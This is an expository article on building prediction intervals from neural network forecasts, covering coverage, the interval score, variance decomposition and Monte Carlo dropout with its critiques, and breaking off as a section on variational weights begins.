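# Prediction intervals from Monte Carlo dropout, variational weights and the quantile bootstrap

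## Interval forecasts and how to read them off simulated draws

A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's sales usually returns a single number. Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and the bootstrap are three ways to get a range as well. Each runs a randomised procedure many times and uses the spread of the resulting forecasts to set a lower and an upper limit. Monte Carlo dropout randomises which parts of the network are active, variational inference randomises the network's weights, and the bootstrap randomises the training data.

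### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A point forecast is one number for a future quantity. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, defined an interval forecast as two limits between which the forecaster expects the future value to fall with a given probability. Chatfield's example is a sales manager who wants a single target figure for demand. Making too much ties up money in stock and making too little loses sales, and a single figure doesn't help the manager weigh these risks against each other.

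Chatfield preferred the name "prediction interval" for an interval forecast and kept "confidence interval" for an interval around a fixed but unknown parameter, such as a mean. Not everyone separates the terms, and confusing them matters because the two intervals can differ greatly in width. As someone keeps rolling a fair die, a confidence interval for the mean roll narrows around 3.5, while a prediction interval for the next roll still runs from about 1 to 6.

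For neural networks, Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, put the same distinction into one line. Write $y$ for the outcome, $f(x)$ for the true mean outcome at input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the network's forecast and $\varepsilon$ for the noise that no function of $x$ can predict. Then

$$y-\hat f(x)=\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)+\varepsilon .$$

A confidence interval accounts for the term in parentheses, which is how far the network's output is from the true mean. A prediction interval accounts for the entire left-hand side, so it must enclose the confidence interval at the same level.

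The intervals described so far each cover a single outcome. If a forecaster issues a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Chatfield warned about this and noted that joint intervals for a whole path need their own techniques.

### Coverage and width

The probability attached to an interval is its nominal coverage. The share of test outcomes that fall inside their intervals is the empirical coverage, which Chatfield found tends to be lower than the nominal coverage. This can happen because models usually fit the past better than they forecast the future, the forecaster may have picked the wrong model, and the world may change after the model is fitted.

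A prediction interval can have the right coverage on average (marginal coverage) but the wrong coverage at every given input (conditional coverage). Suppose quiet and noisy days are equally common, and forecast errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on quiet days and 3 on noisy days. A forecaster who ignores the difference and always reports the point forecast plus or minus 4.93 gets 95% coverage overall. But the interval contains practically every outcome on quiet days and only 90% of them on noisy days, when the miss rate is twice the nominal 5%.

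Analysts at Statnett, the operator of Norway's power grid, wanted 80% intervals for the flow of balancing power on the Skagerrak cables between Norway and Denmark. Forecast errors there depend heavily on the inputs. The flow is exactly zero when the cables have no spare capacity in either direction, and hard to predict when they have plenty in both. One method put the same margin around every forecast. Its intervals covered 80% of the test outcomes with an average width of 175 megawatts, but they included flows that were physically impossible at the time. Another method used decision trees trained to predict the lower and upper limits directly from the inputs, and also covered 80%, with an average width of 151 megawatts.

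A coverage figure needs a width beside it, because widening the intervals can raise coverage. As Statnett pointed out, even two horizontal lines will match the target coverage exactly if they are the right distance apart. Width alone is not enough either. A third Statnett method, which used only the twenty most recent errors, had an average width of 148, about the same as the trees, but its coverage was 56%.

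### One number for both

The interval score combines the two. Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommended it for COVID-19 forecasts, which many teams submitted as intervals rather than as full distributions. For an interval with limits $l$ and $u$, nominal coverage $1-\alpha$ and outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u),$$

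where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The first term is the width, and the other two are penalties that grow with the distance by which the outcome missed.

Suppose a 95% interval runs from 90 to 130. Here $\alpha=0.05$, so each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score, and lower scores are better. An outcome of 120 scores 40, the interval's width. An outcome of 133 scores $40+40\times 3=160$. A wider interval from 80 to 140 scores 60 for both outcomes. Over twenty forecasts with nineteen outcomes inside both intervals and one at 133, the narrower interval does better, averaging 46 against 60.

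The factor $2/\alpha$ ensures that a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Raising the upper limit by one small unit adds one unit to the width of every forecast, and reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ units whenever the outcome lies above the limit. These effects balance on average when the outcome lies above the limit with probability $\alpha/2$. For a 95% interval this probability is 2.5%, so the best upper limit is the true 97.5% point. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the true 2.5% point.

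For the quiet and noisy days, the score separates intervals that we would rank wrongly by coverage and width. The figures below follow from the normal distribution.

| 95% interval | Half-width, quiet / noisy | Coverage, quiet / noisy | Average coverage | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin every day | 4.93 / 4.93 | 100% / 90% | 95% | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Narrowest on average | 2.30 / 5.28 | 97.9% / 92.1% | 95% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
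| True percentiles for each kind of day | 1.96 / 5.88 | 95% / 95% | 95% | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The middle row has exactly the right average coverage and the smallest average width. It saves width by covering less on noisy days, when each percentage point of coverage requires more width. Its score is slightly worse than that of the true percentiles. On Statnett's data the gaps were larger: 218 for the trees, 300 for the constant margin and 413 for the recent-errors method.

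Scores are in the units of the outcome, so an average over several series mostly reflects the series with the largest values. Bracher and colleagues also advised looking at each horizon separately, because scores for distant dates tend to vary more and can dominate the mean.

### How precisely a test measures coverage

Empirical coverage is a proportion, so with $n$ independent test outcomes and true coverage $c$, its standard error is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. For 300 outcomes and 95% coverage, that is 1.3 percentage points. A method that truly covers 95% will often show 94% or 96%, and occasionally 92.5%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes 1,900 outcomes, so many rankings of methods by coverage rest on differences too small to distinguish from sampling error.

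Heskes tested intervals with a nominal coverage of 68% on synthetic data, using 50 training points, an ensemble of 25 small networks and 1,000 test points. Heskes's own method covered 65% of the test points and a simpler one covered 58%. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 65% is two standard errors below the target and 58% is almost seven below, too far to be explained by the random choice of test points.

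It could still be partly due to chance in the training points. Both figures come from one training set of 50, and another 50 would have produced different networks and intervals. The formula gives how precisely a test measures the coverage of one fitted model. Assessing how a method performs in general also requires repeating the fitting on other training sets.

Independence is the other doubtful assumption, especially in time series, where misses tend to cluster. Statnett's test set had about 5,600 outcomes, which were consecutive quarter-hours from about 58 days. If the outcomes were all independent, the standard error for 80% coverage would be half a percentage point. If all the outcomes within a day hit or missed together, there would be only 58 independent results, and the standard error would be about 5 points. The actual standard error is presumably somewhere between the two.

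### Two sources of variance

How wide should the interval be? The line from Heskes splits the forecast error into the network's distance from the true mean and the noise in the outcome. The noise in a new outcome has nothing to do with the data that trained the network, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{outcome}}(x)=\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}}(x).$$

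The left side is the variance of the outcome around the forecast. The right side contains the outcome noise (often called aleatoric uncertainty) and the variance of the fitted function, which measures model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty). Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2020), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, used this equation to compare several kinds of interval, assuming the same noise variance at every input. This assumption is a simplification that would fail badly on the Skagerrak cables. Heskes let the noise variance change with $x$.

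The total variance is the sum of the noise and model variances, so the larger source dominates. If the noise standard deviation is 4 and the model standard deviation is 3, the total standard deviation is 5, and a 95% normal interval extends 9.8 either side of the forecast. Enough extra data to halve the model standard deviation would reduce that to 8.4, but no amount of data would reduce it below 7.8, the half-width due to noise alone. Draws that vary only the fitted function omit the noise, so an interval made from them falls short of its nominal coverage.

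The division between noise and model uncertainty depends on the inputs. For this reason, Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications*, objected to the common label "irreducible" for the noise. Adding outdoor temperature to a demand model, for example, makes some of what looked like noise predictable. It may also raise model uncertainty, because the network now has to learn a more complicated relationship from the same number of observations. It is therefore sensible to look for better inputs when noise dominates, and to collect more observations or change the model when model uncertainty does.

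Model uncertainty also varies with the input and should be largest where training data are sparse. In Heskes's experiment, the intervals kept widening outside the range of the training inputs and were also wider in the middle of the range, where the training set had few points.

The equation has no term for bias. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues split the error into three parts rather than two, the third being the systematic gap between the best function the network can represent and the true one. This gap moves the centre of the interval without adding to its variance. In the typical case Heskes gave, a network trained on limited data smooths over a sharp peak, so its forecasts there are too low in run after run. The random variation between runs does not reveal this error. Heskes assumed that the bias was small, and conceded that this assumption generally makes the intervals too narrow.

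### Where the draws come from

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable factor, called a weight, and adds the products and a constant. It then applies a simple transformation, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. The weights are then fixed, so the same input always gives the same forecast, and getting a spread of forecasts requires some source of variation.

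Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and then switches off a random selection of its units for each forecast. Variational inference fits a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each, and draws a new set of weights from that distribution for every forecast. The bootstrap draws observations with replacement from the original sample and trains a new network on them for each forecast. These networks usually also differ somewhat because their weights start at random values.

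One forecast from one such run is a draw, or synthetic forecast, and many draws for the same quantity make up the forecast distribution.

### From draws to limits

The limits of a 95% interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the $T$ draws. With 1,000 draws these are, by the simplest convention, the 25th and 975th values in ascending order. The same procedure works for all three methods. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues gave it for bootstrapped networks, and Statnett used it for networks with distributions over their weights. A variant uses as limits the reflections of the two percentiles about the original point forecast.

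With few draws, the choice of convention matters. For 50 draws, 2.5% of the way up the sorted list is position 1.25, and software may round up to the second-smallest draw or interpolate between neighbours. If the outcome comes from the same distribution as the draws, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps they create, counting the two open ends. The interval from the second-smallest to the second-largest draw spans 47 of those gaps, so it contains the outcome 92% of the time. The interval from the smallest to the largest contains it 96% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the interval from the 25th to the 975th contains the outcome 94.9% of the time, and the choice of convention makes almost no difference.

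The limits are also noisy. Let $q$ be the true point below which a share $p$ of the forecast distribution lies. The share of $T$ independent draws that fall below $q$ varies from one batch to the next with standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. Dividing by the density $f(q)$, the height of the distribution's curve at $q$, converts an error in the share into an error in the position:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat q)\approx\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}}{f(q)} .$$

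The density is small in the tails, where draws are sparse, and that is why outer percentiles are hard to pin down. For draws from a standard normal distribution, the 2.5% point lies at −1.96 and the density there is 0.058. With 50 draws the standard error is 0.38 standard deviations. The median, from the same 50 draws, has a standard error of 0.18. (The formula is an approximation for large $T$ and gives only a rough figure at 50, when on average little more than one draw lies below the point in question.)

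The normal-approximation interval is a steadier alternative, but it assumes that the draws follow a normal distribution. It takes the mean of the draws plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation, so every draw helps determine both limits. If the draws are normal, the errors in the lower limit compare as follows, in units of the draws' standard deviation.

| Number of draws | Sorted percentile | Normal approximation |
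|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The sorted percentile needs about two and a half times as many draws as a symmetric interval for the same precision, but it doesn't assume that the forecast distribution is symmetric. If the distribution is lopsided, as it often was for the Skagerrak flows, a symmetric interval puts its limits in the wrong places, however many draws are used.

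With 50 draws, the errors in the two limits together make the width of a percentile interval wrong by about 14%. With 1,000 draws the error is 3%, which is small compared with most other sources of error. More draws bring the limits closer to the percentiles of the forecast distribution, but they don't correct a distribution that is too narrow or off-centre.

The practical number of draws depends on the method. Heskes, who had to train a new network for each draw, suggested 20 to 50 and built the intervals from a mean and a standard deviation, because finer bootstrap corrections would have needed far more refits. With dropout or variational weights, each draw takes only another pass through a trained network, so a thousand draws are usually feasible.

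## Dropout sampling: the case for reusing one trained network

Dropout began as a way to keep neural networks from overfitting, or fitting the noise in the training data as well as the pattern. It switches off a random selection of units at every training pass, so the fit can't depend on any particular combination of them. Forecasters normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the same input gives a different forecast each time.

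### The procedure

1. Choose a dropout rate, the probability that a unit is off in any one pass. Published values range from below 0.01 to 0.5.
2. Train the network with dropout, drawing a fresh mask for every training example. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks each unit as on or off.
3. To forecast, run the same input through the trained network $T$ times, with dropout still on and a fresh mask each time.
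4. Collect the $T$ outputs, which are the draws that set the interval's limits.

Switching off a tenth of the units would lower the sum that reaches the next layer by about a tenth. To compensate, common software divides the values of the remaining units by the keep probability $p$, which is one minus the dropout rate. This inverted scaling leaves the sum unchanged on average.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named and justified the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They used 1,000 passes for their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable mean and spread, though ten are too few for percentile limits.

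The main attraction of Monte Carlo dropout is that it needs only one training run and no new architecture. A network already trained with dropout can produce sampled forecasts without retraining. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared dropout with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks that predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. The dropout network took about 2.6 hours to train, while the ten networks took about an hour each on a faster processor.

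Forecasting takes more computation, but Gal and Ghahramani noted that the passes can run at the same time, so they need not take longer than a single pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objected that small devices may lack the capacity for this. On ordinary hardware, the passes take little time whether or not they run at the same time. Perreault Levasseur, Hezaveh and Wechsler (2017), in *Uncertainties in Parameters Estimated with Neural Networks*, studied gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. A few hundred draws took a few seconds on one graphics processor, which was more than ten million times faster than fitting a lens model the traditional way.

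Gal and Ghahramani also tested forecasts on ten standard regression datasets, using small networks. They scored each method by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast distribution gives to the actual outcome. They averaged this score over test cases, and a higher average is better. Dropout beat both an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation on all ten datasets.

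Part of that success had little to do with dropout. On the Boston house-price data, dropout scored −2.46 and probabilistic backpropagation −2.57. The same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59. Every pass through that network gave the same prediction, so its spread came entirely from a constant noise term that the researchers had tuned on held-out data. Using dropout improved the score by 0.13, about twice the standard error of the dropout score.

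### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani argue that the spread in forecasts from randomly disabling units measures uncertainty because training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference.

A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior distribution over the weights, and the data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit well. Write $\omega$ for all the weights and $X,Y$ for the training inputs and outcomes. The distribution of a new outcome $y^*$ at input $x^*$ averages over the posterior:

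$$p(y^*\mid x^*,X,Y)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid X,Y)\,d\omega .$$

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ in which the weight matrix of layer $i$ is

$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_{i,1},z_{i,2},\dots),\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i).$$

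Training adjusts the numbers in $M_i$. Each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so each column of weights either keeps its trained values or is set to zero. Setting a column to zero has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so running a pass with weights drawn from $q$ is the same as running a pass with dropout.

The closest $q$ is the one that minimises

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big).$$

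The integral measures how badly the network fits the data, averaged over masks. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p(\omega)$. Dropout training already uses one random mask per training example, which gives an unbiased estimate of the integral. The divergence is approximately a multiple of the sum of squared weights, a penalty that most practitioners already add to the training loss as weight decay.

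For normally distributed noise with variance $1/\tau$, the objective over $N$ training examples becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \tfrac12\,(y_n-\hat y_n)^2+\frac{p\,l^2}{2\tau N}\sum_i\lVert M_i\rVert^2 ,$$

apart from a similar penalty on the constants. Here $l$ is the prior length scale. A larger $l$ means that the prior expects smaller weights and therefore smoother functions. In ordinary dropout training, a single number $\lambda$, the weight decay, multiplies the squared weights. Setting the two multipliers equal gives the formula for the precision $\tau$:

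$$\tau=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

The predictive variance is then the noise variance plus the variance of the draws $\hat y_t$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t\Big)^2 ,$$

which has the same two parts as the variance equation for networks in general.

Suppose $p=0.9$, $l=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.0001$. Then $\tau=4.5$, and the noise standard deviation is 0.47. If the draws have a standard deviation of 0.3, the total standard deviation is 0.56. Doubling $N$ with the other values fixed raises the formula's noise standard deviation to 0.67, although the outcomes are no noisier.

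So the formula is a consistency condition between settings, and a forecaster can't use it to discover the noise from an arbitrary weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani tuned $\tau$ on held-out data and let the formula fix the weight decay, which must then shrink in proportion to $1/N$. (A practical trap is that the loss above uses half the squared error. With the plain squared error, the 2 in the formula disappears.)

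### How the dropout rate sets the spread

A simple case shows where the spread comes from. Let the forecast be a sum of contributions $c_j$, each the product of a unit's value and its weight in the output layer, and apply dropout to those units only. With inverted scaling, a draw is $\sum_j c_jz_j/p$. Each $z_j$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j c_j^2 .$$

All the networks in this table forecast 100 on average.

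| Contributions | Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of size 2 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 50 of size 2 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| 500 of size 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 500 of size 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the spread, while dividing the same forecast among ten times as many units cuts the spread by a factor of about three. The formula doesn't include the noise in the outcomes or the number of training examples.

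They could still affect the spread through the contributions, because training chooses those. Averaged over masks, the squared error for one training example is

$$\Big(y-\sum_jc_j\Big)^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_jc_j^2 ,$$

so dropout training penalises the variance of its own draws. A higher rate means a heavier penalty, which favours spreading the forecast over more units, and this partly offsets the direct effect of the rate. Gal and Ghahramani saw something of the kind in networks with 1,024 units per layer, trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Early in training, a rate of 0.2 gave a wider spread than 0.1. By the end the two were almost indistinguishable. With unchanged contributions, the table's formula would have made the spread at 0.2 half as wide again.

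### Osband's objection

The penalty on variance has the same weight relative to the fit no matter how many examples there are, because the loss is an average over examples. Ian Osband argued in 2016 that this disqualifies dropout as a measure of model uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) restated the argument as a short lemma. If every training example is copied a thousand times, the average loss doesn't change, so the best weights don't change either, and at a fixed dropout rate the draws have the same distribution as before.

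Exact copies carry no new information in practice, and Osband and colleagues called the lemma "somewhat contrived". It also assumes a fixed weight decay, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's falls as $1/N$. But removing the weight decay altogether doesn't remove the spread, as Osband and colleagues' other example shows. They used a network of $d$ units to estimate nothing more than the mean of a variable. After training, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the draws satisfy

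$$\sigma=\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{d\,p}}$$

whatever the weight decay. With 50 units, a dropout rate of 0.1 and a mean of 100, this gives the 4.7 of the table again. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 20. The usual standard error of a mean, $20/\sqrt n$, makes a useful comparison.

| Observations | Standard error of the mean | Standard deviation of the dropout draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4.7 |
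| 18 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

The spread from dropout is correct at 18 observations only by coincidence. It is too narrow with fewer observations and too wide with more. The spread also depends on where the scale puts zero. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius gets a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees, while the same temperature in kelvin, 293, gets 13.8. This dependence is milder in practice because real networks usually have a constant that dropout leaves alone, and forecasters standardise their outcomes.

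For a prediction interval, this objection is serious when noise is low and the sample is large, but it matters little when noise dominates. With 10,000 observations, adding the noise to the draws gives a total standard deviation of 20.5 instead of the correct 20.0, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 2, the total with 100 observations would be 5.1 instead of 2.0.

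Experiments with low noise do show the problem. In a test from *NOMU* (2021), which proposes a rival method, the spread of the dropout draws at every training input was more than 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. Dropout intervals can also be too wide in applied work, as in *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026), where nominal 95% intervals covered 99.0% of the outcomes.

The evidence is less one-sided when the training set grows with new real data rather than copies. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) formally required that model uncertainty never increase as training data are added. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found that dropout met this requirement on images of handwritten digits but not on CIFAR10, a harder set of photographs, where uncertainty rose and fell as the training set grew. Ensembles of separately trained networks failed in much the same way,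 so the problem on CIFAR10 isn't specific to dropout. *B-BACN* (2023), a study of cracks in images of pavement and concrete, reported that the dropout variance did not steadily approach zero with more data. All of these are classification tasks, whose outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1. When a network becomes more confident in a class, it may give nearly the same probability under every mask, which would shrink the spread for a reason that doesn't apply to forecasts of a quantity.

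### Tuning the rate on held-out data

If a fixed dropout rate gives the wrong spread, one remedy is to choose a better rate. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues did this with networks that estimate eight properties of a lens from a simulated image. They trained networks with keep probabilities of 80%, 90%, 97% and 99%, then made 2,000 passes for each of 1,000 new images. They added random noise to every draw, with a variance that the network predicted, and counted how often the resulting intervals contained the true values.

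Perreault Levasseur and colleagues found that the intervals were too wide at keep probabilities of 80% and 90%, and slightly too narrow at 99%. At 97%, a dropout rate of 0.03, average coverage was close to nominal at all three levels they checked. They concluded that forecasters should tune the dropout rate to get accurate uncertainty estimates.

| Nominal coverage | Average over the eight properties | Lowest | Highest |
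|---|---|---|---|
| 68.3% | 66.9% | 62.0% | 74.8% |
| 95.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% |

The average coverage is closer to the target than the coverage for individual properties. With 1,000 test images, the standard error at the 68.3% level is 1.5 percentage points, so both 62.0% and 74.8% are more than four standard errors from the target. A single dropout rate for the whole network can't raise coverage for some properties while lowering it for others. At the 95.5% level, which is closer to what most forecasters want, the errors are small enough to accept.

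This reply to Osband works only if the forecaster tunes for the quality of the intervals and repeats the search as the data grow. Many people tune for accuracy instead. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search over dropout rate and weight decay in which accuracy was highest at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers chose 12.5%. In the example with fifty contributions of 2, going from 8% to 18% raises the standard deviation of the draws from 4.2 to 6.6. Retraining would reduce the difference, but rates that give about the same accuracy can still give quite different intervals.

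A forecaster can also leave the dropout rate unchanged and correct the percentile levels afterwards. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) uses this approach because raw dropout percentiles have no guaranteed coverage.

### Learning the rate

Each candidate rate needs its own training run, and the best rate may differ between layers. Five candidates for each of four layers make 625 combinations. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) adjusted the rates during training, together with the weights. They conceded much of Osband's point, describing the behaviour at a fixed rate as a "degeneracy" and thanking Osband for discussions that led to the work.

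Their method keeps a part of the Bayesian objective that drops out when the rate is fixed. Write $r=1-p$ for the dropout rate and $K$ for the number of units feeding a layer. The layer's share of the divergence from the prior, per training example, is then proportional to

$$\frac1N\left[\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,H(r)\right],\qquad H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r).$$

The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at $r=0.5$, so it pulls the rate towards one half, more strongly in wide layers. The training error pulls the rate towards zero, because random switching makes the fit worse. As $N$ grows, the bracket counts for less and the training error dominates. In the chapter *Deep Insights* of his doctoral thesis, Gal proved for linear regression that the best dropout rate goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

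Training adjusts a setting by following the slope of the loss, and a switch that is either on or off provides no slope to follow. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a number between 0 and 1,

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is random and uniform between 0 and 1, and $t$ is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. The unit's value is multiplied by $1-\tilde z$. At a rate of 0.1, $u=0.8$ gives $\tilde z=0.0003$, so the unit is practically on, and $u=0.95$ gives 0.9994, so it is practically off. Only values of $u$ close to 0.9 produce something in between. The formula is smooth in $r$, so the slope exists.

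To test whether uncertainty now shrank with more data, Gal and colleagues generated between 10 and 10,000 points from the line $y=2x+8$ with a noise standard deviation of 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4 as the data grew. In the thesis's version of the experiment, a thousandfold increase in data only about halved the plotted standard deviation of the draws, from roughly 1.1 to 0.6. A conventional regression with 100 free parameters, far more than a line needs, would have an average standard error of 0.1 at 10,000 points.

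Adding the noise again hides most of the excess. The total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1+0.6^2}=1.17$, so a nominal 95% interval built from it would cover about 98% if its centre were right. Osband and colleagues acknowledged that learning the rate improves the approximation with enough data, but the experiment supports their objection that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it gets to the exact posterior.

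On nine regression datasets, learned dropout rates did about as well as hand-tuned ones, with better log-likelihood on four and worse on five. They had been worse on eight before a final re-estimation of the noise variance, which changed neither the learned rates nor the forecasts. For these scores, getting the noise right mattered more than how the rate was chosen. Learning the rates saves time because one training run replaces the whole search. The crash-simulation network of 2026 used learned dropout in 25 layers.

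The objective can also favour a bad dropout rate. In *Deep Insights*, Gal compared the objective with test log-likelihood at several fixed rates. When the assumed noise variance was 1/20 or 1/50, the same rates did well on both measures. When it was 1/10, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the test log-likelihood was worse. Gal suggested that the prior may have outweighed the data in such a large network, and repeating the test with a thousand times as much data did bring the two measures back into agreement. Another possibility Gal raised is that the rate isn't part of the approximation, and that changing it changes the model.

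### How close the approximation is

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) examined that last possibility in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* and concluded that MC dropout is not Bayesian. Papers on forecasting, such as *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), still commonly describe dropout sampling as equivalent to variational inference. That equivalence concerns what training minimises and doesn't establish how close the best distribution of this form comes to the posterior.

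Le Folgoc and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The true function was a sum of ten bumps with randomly drawn heights, and the noise was known. Dropout sets each height to either zero or its trained value, which allows only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible functions. The true function was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. The divergence between the exact posterior and the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for normal distributions over the heights.

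The infinity is a weaker objection than it seems, because the percentiles of a finite set of functions can still be accurate even though the set gives zero probability to almost every function. The fifty networks of a bootstrap are one such set. Gal's thesis had also dealt with the formal difficulty by defining the prior over the finite set of numbers that a computer can store.

Le Folgoc and colleagues had a better argument, based on where the possible values lie, which is what matters for an interval. The trained weights alone determine these locations, so the spread depends on the size of a weight rather than on how well the data determine it. Suppose the data pin down a weight of 2 to within 0.1 but leave a weight of 0.1 uncertain by 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1 with inverted scaling, their standard deviations are 0.67 and 0.03, so dropout gives the larger spread to the weight that the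 data determine better.

Le Folgoc and colleagues proposed interpreting dropout as a different model, in which each weight is either present or absent with a chosen prior probability. A full Bayesian treatment would update those probabilities from the data. Dropout with a fixed rate samples from the prior probabilities without updating them, which is another form of Osband's complaint. Learning one rate per layer does update them, but only by the same amount for every weight in the layer.

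The consequences are clearest where a stretch of input values has no training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) tested this with a gap in the middle of the training inputs. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model used as a reference for this kind of uncertainty, increased much more inside the gap. The dropout network's spread stayed constant across the input range, although its errors in the gap were large.

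The variance formula reconciles this with Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide forecasts, which did become less certain beyond the end of the data. Many networks use units that replace negative values with zero and pass positive ones on. Far outside the range of the training inputs, the values of such units keep growing, so their contributions and the spread grow too. Gal and Ghahramani also tried units whose values level off, and the spread then levelled off. In both cases the spread depended on the size of the units' values, and the lack of data had no direct influence.

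In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and dropout on that layer, the spread of predictions in the middle of a gap in the data can't exceed the larger of the spreads at its two edges. This is because the variance is a sum of squared functions, each zero on one side of a point and rising in a straight line on the other. Such a sum is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Deeper networks can avoid this limit in principle. In the one-layer network with fixed weights, changing the dropout rate multiplies the spread by the same factor at every input, so a rate high enough to cover the outcomes in the gap makes the intervals too wide everywhere else.

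## Variational weights: the case for learning a distribution over the network

Dropout ties the spread of each weight to its size, so a lack of data in some region doesn't by itself widen the interval there. A network with variational weights learns a separate spread for each weight during training.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Write $D$ for the training data and $\omega$ for all the weights. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

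$$p(\omega\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, by running the network on the training inputs and measuring the fit. The denominator is the integral of the same quantity over every possible setting. The smallest network trained to recognise handwritten digits in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) had about 500,000 weights. Trying only two values of each weight would take $2^{500{,}000}$ runs, and there is no formula for the integral because the network has nonlinear layers.

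Simulation methods avoid computing the denominator by moving through the space of weights and spending more time where the posterior is high. One of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is the usual standard of accuracy, but it scales badly. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) ran it only on networks with one or two hidden layers (those between input and output) because they had trouble getting it to converge on larger ones. When Statnett replaced simulation with variational inference in its power-flow forecasts, training became about 20 times faster.

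### The variational objective

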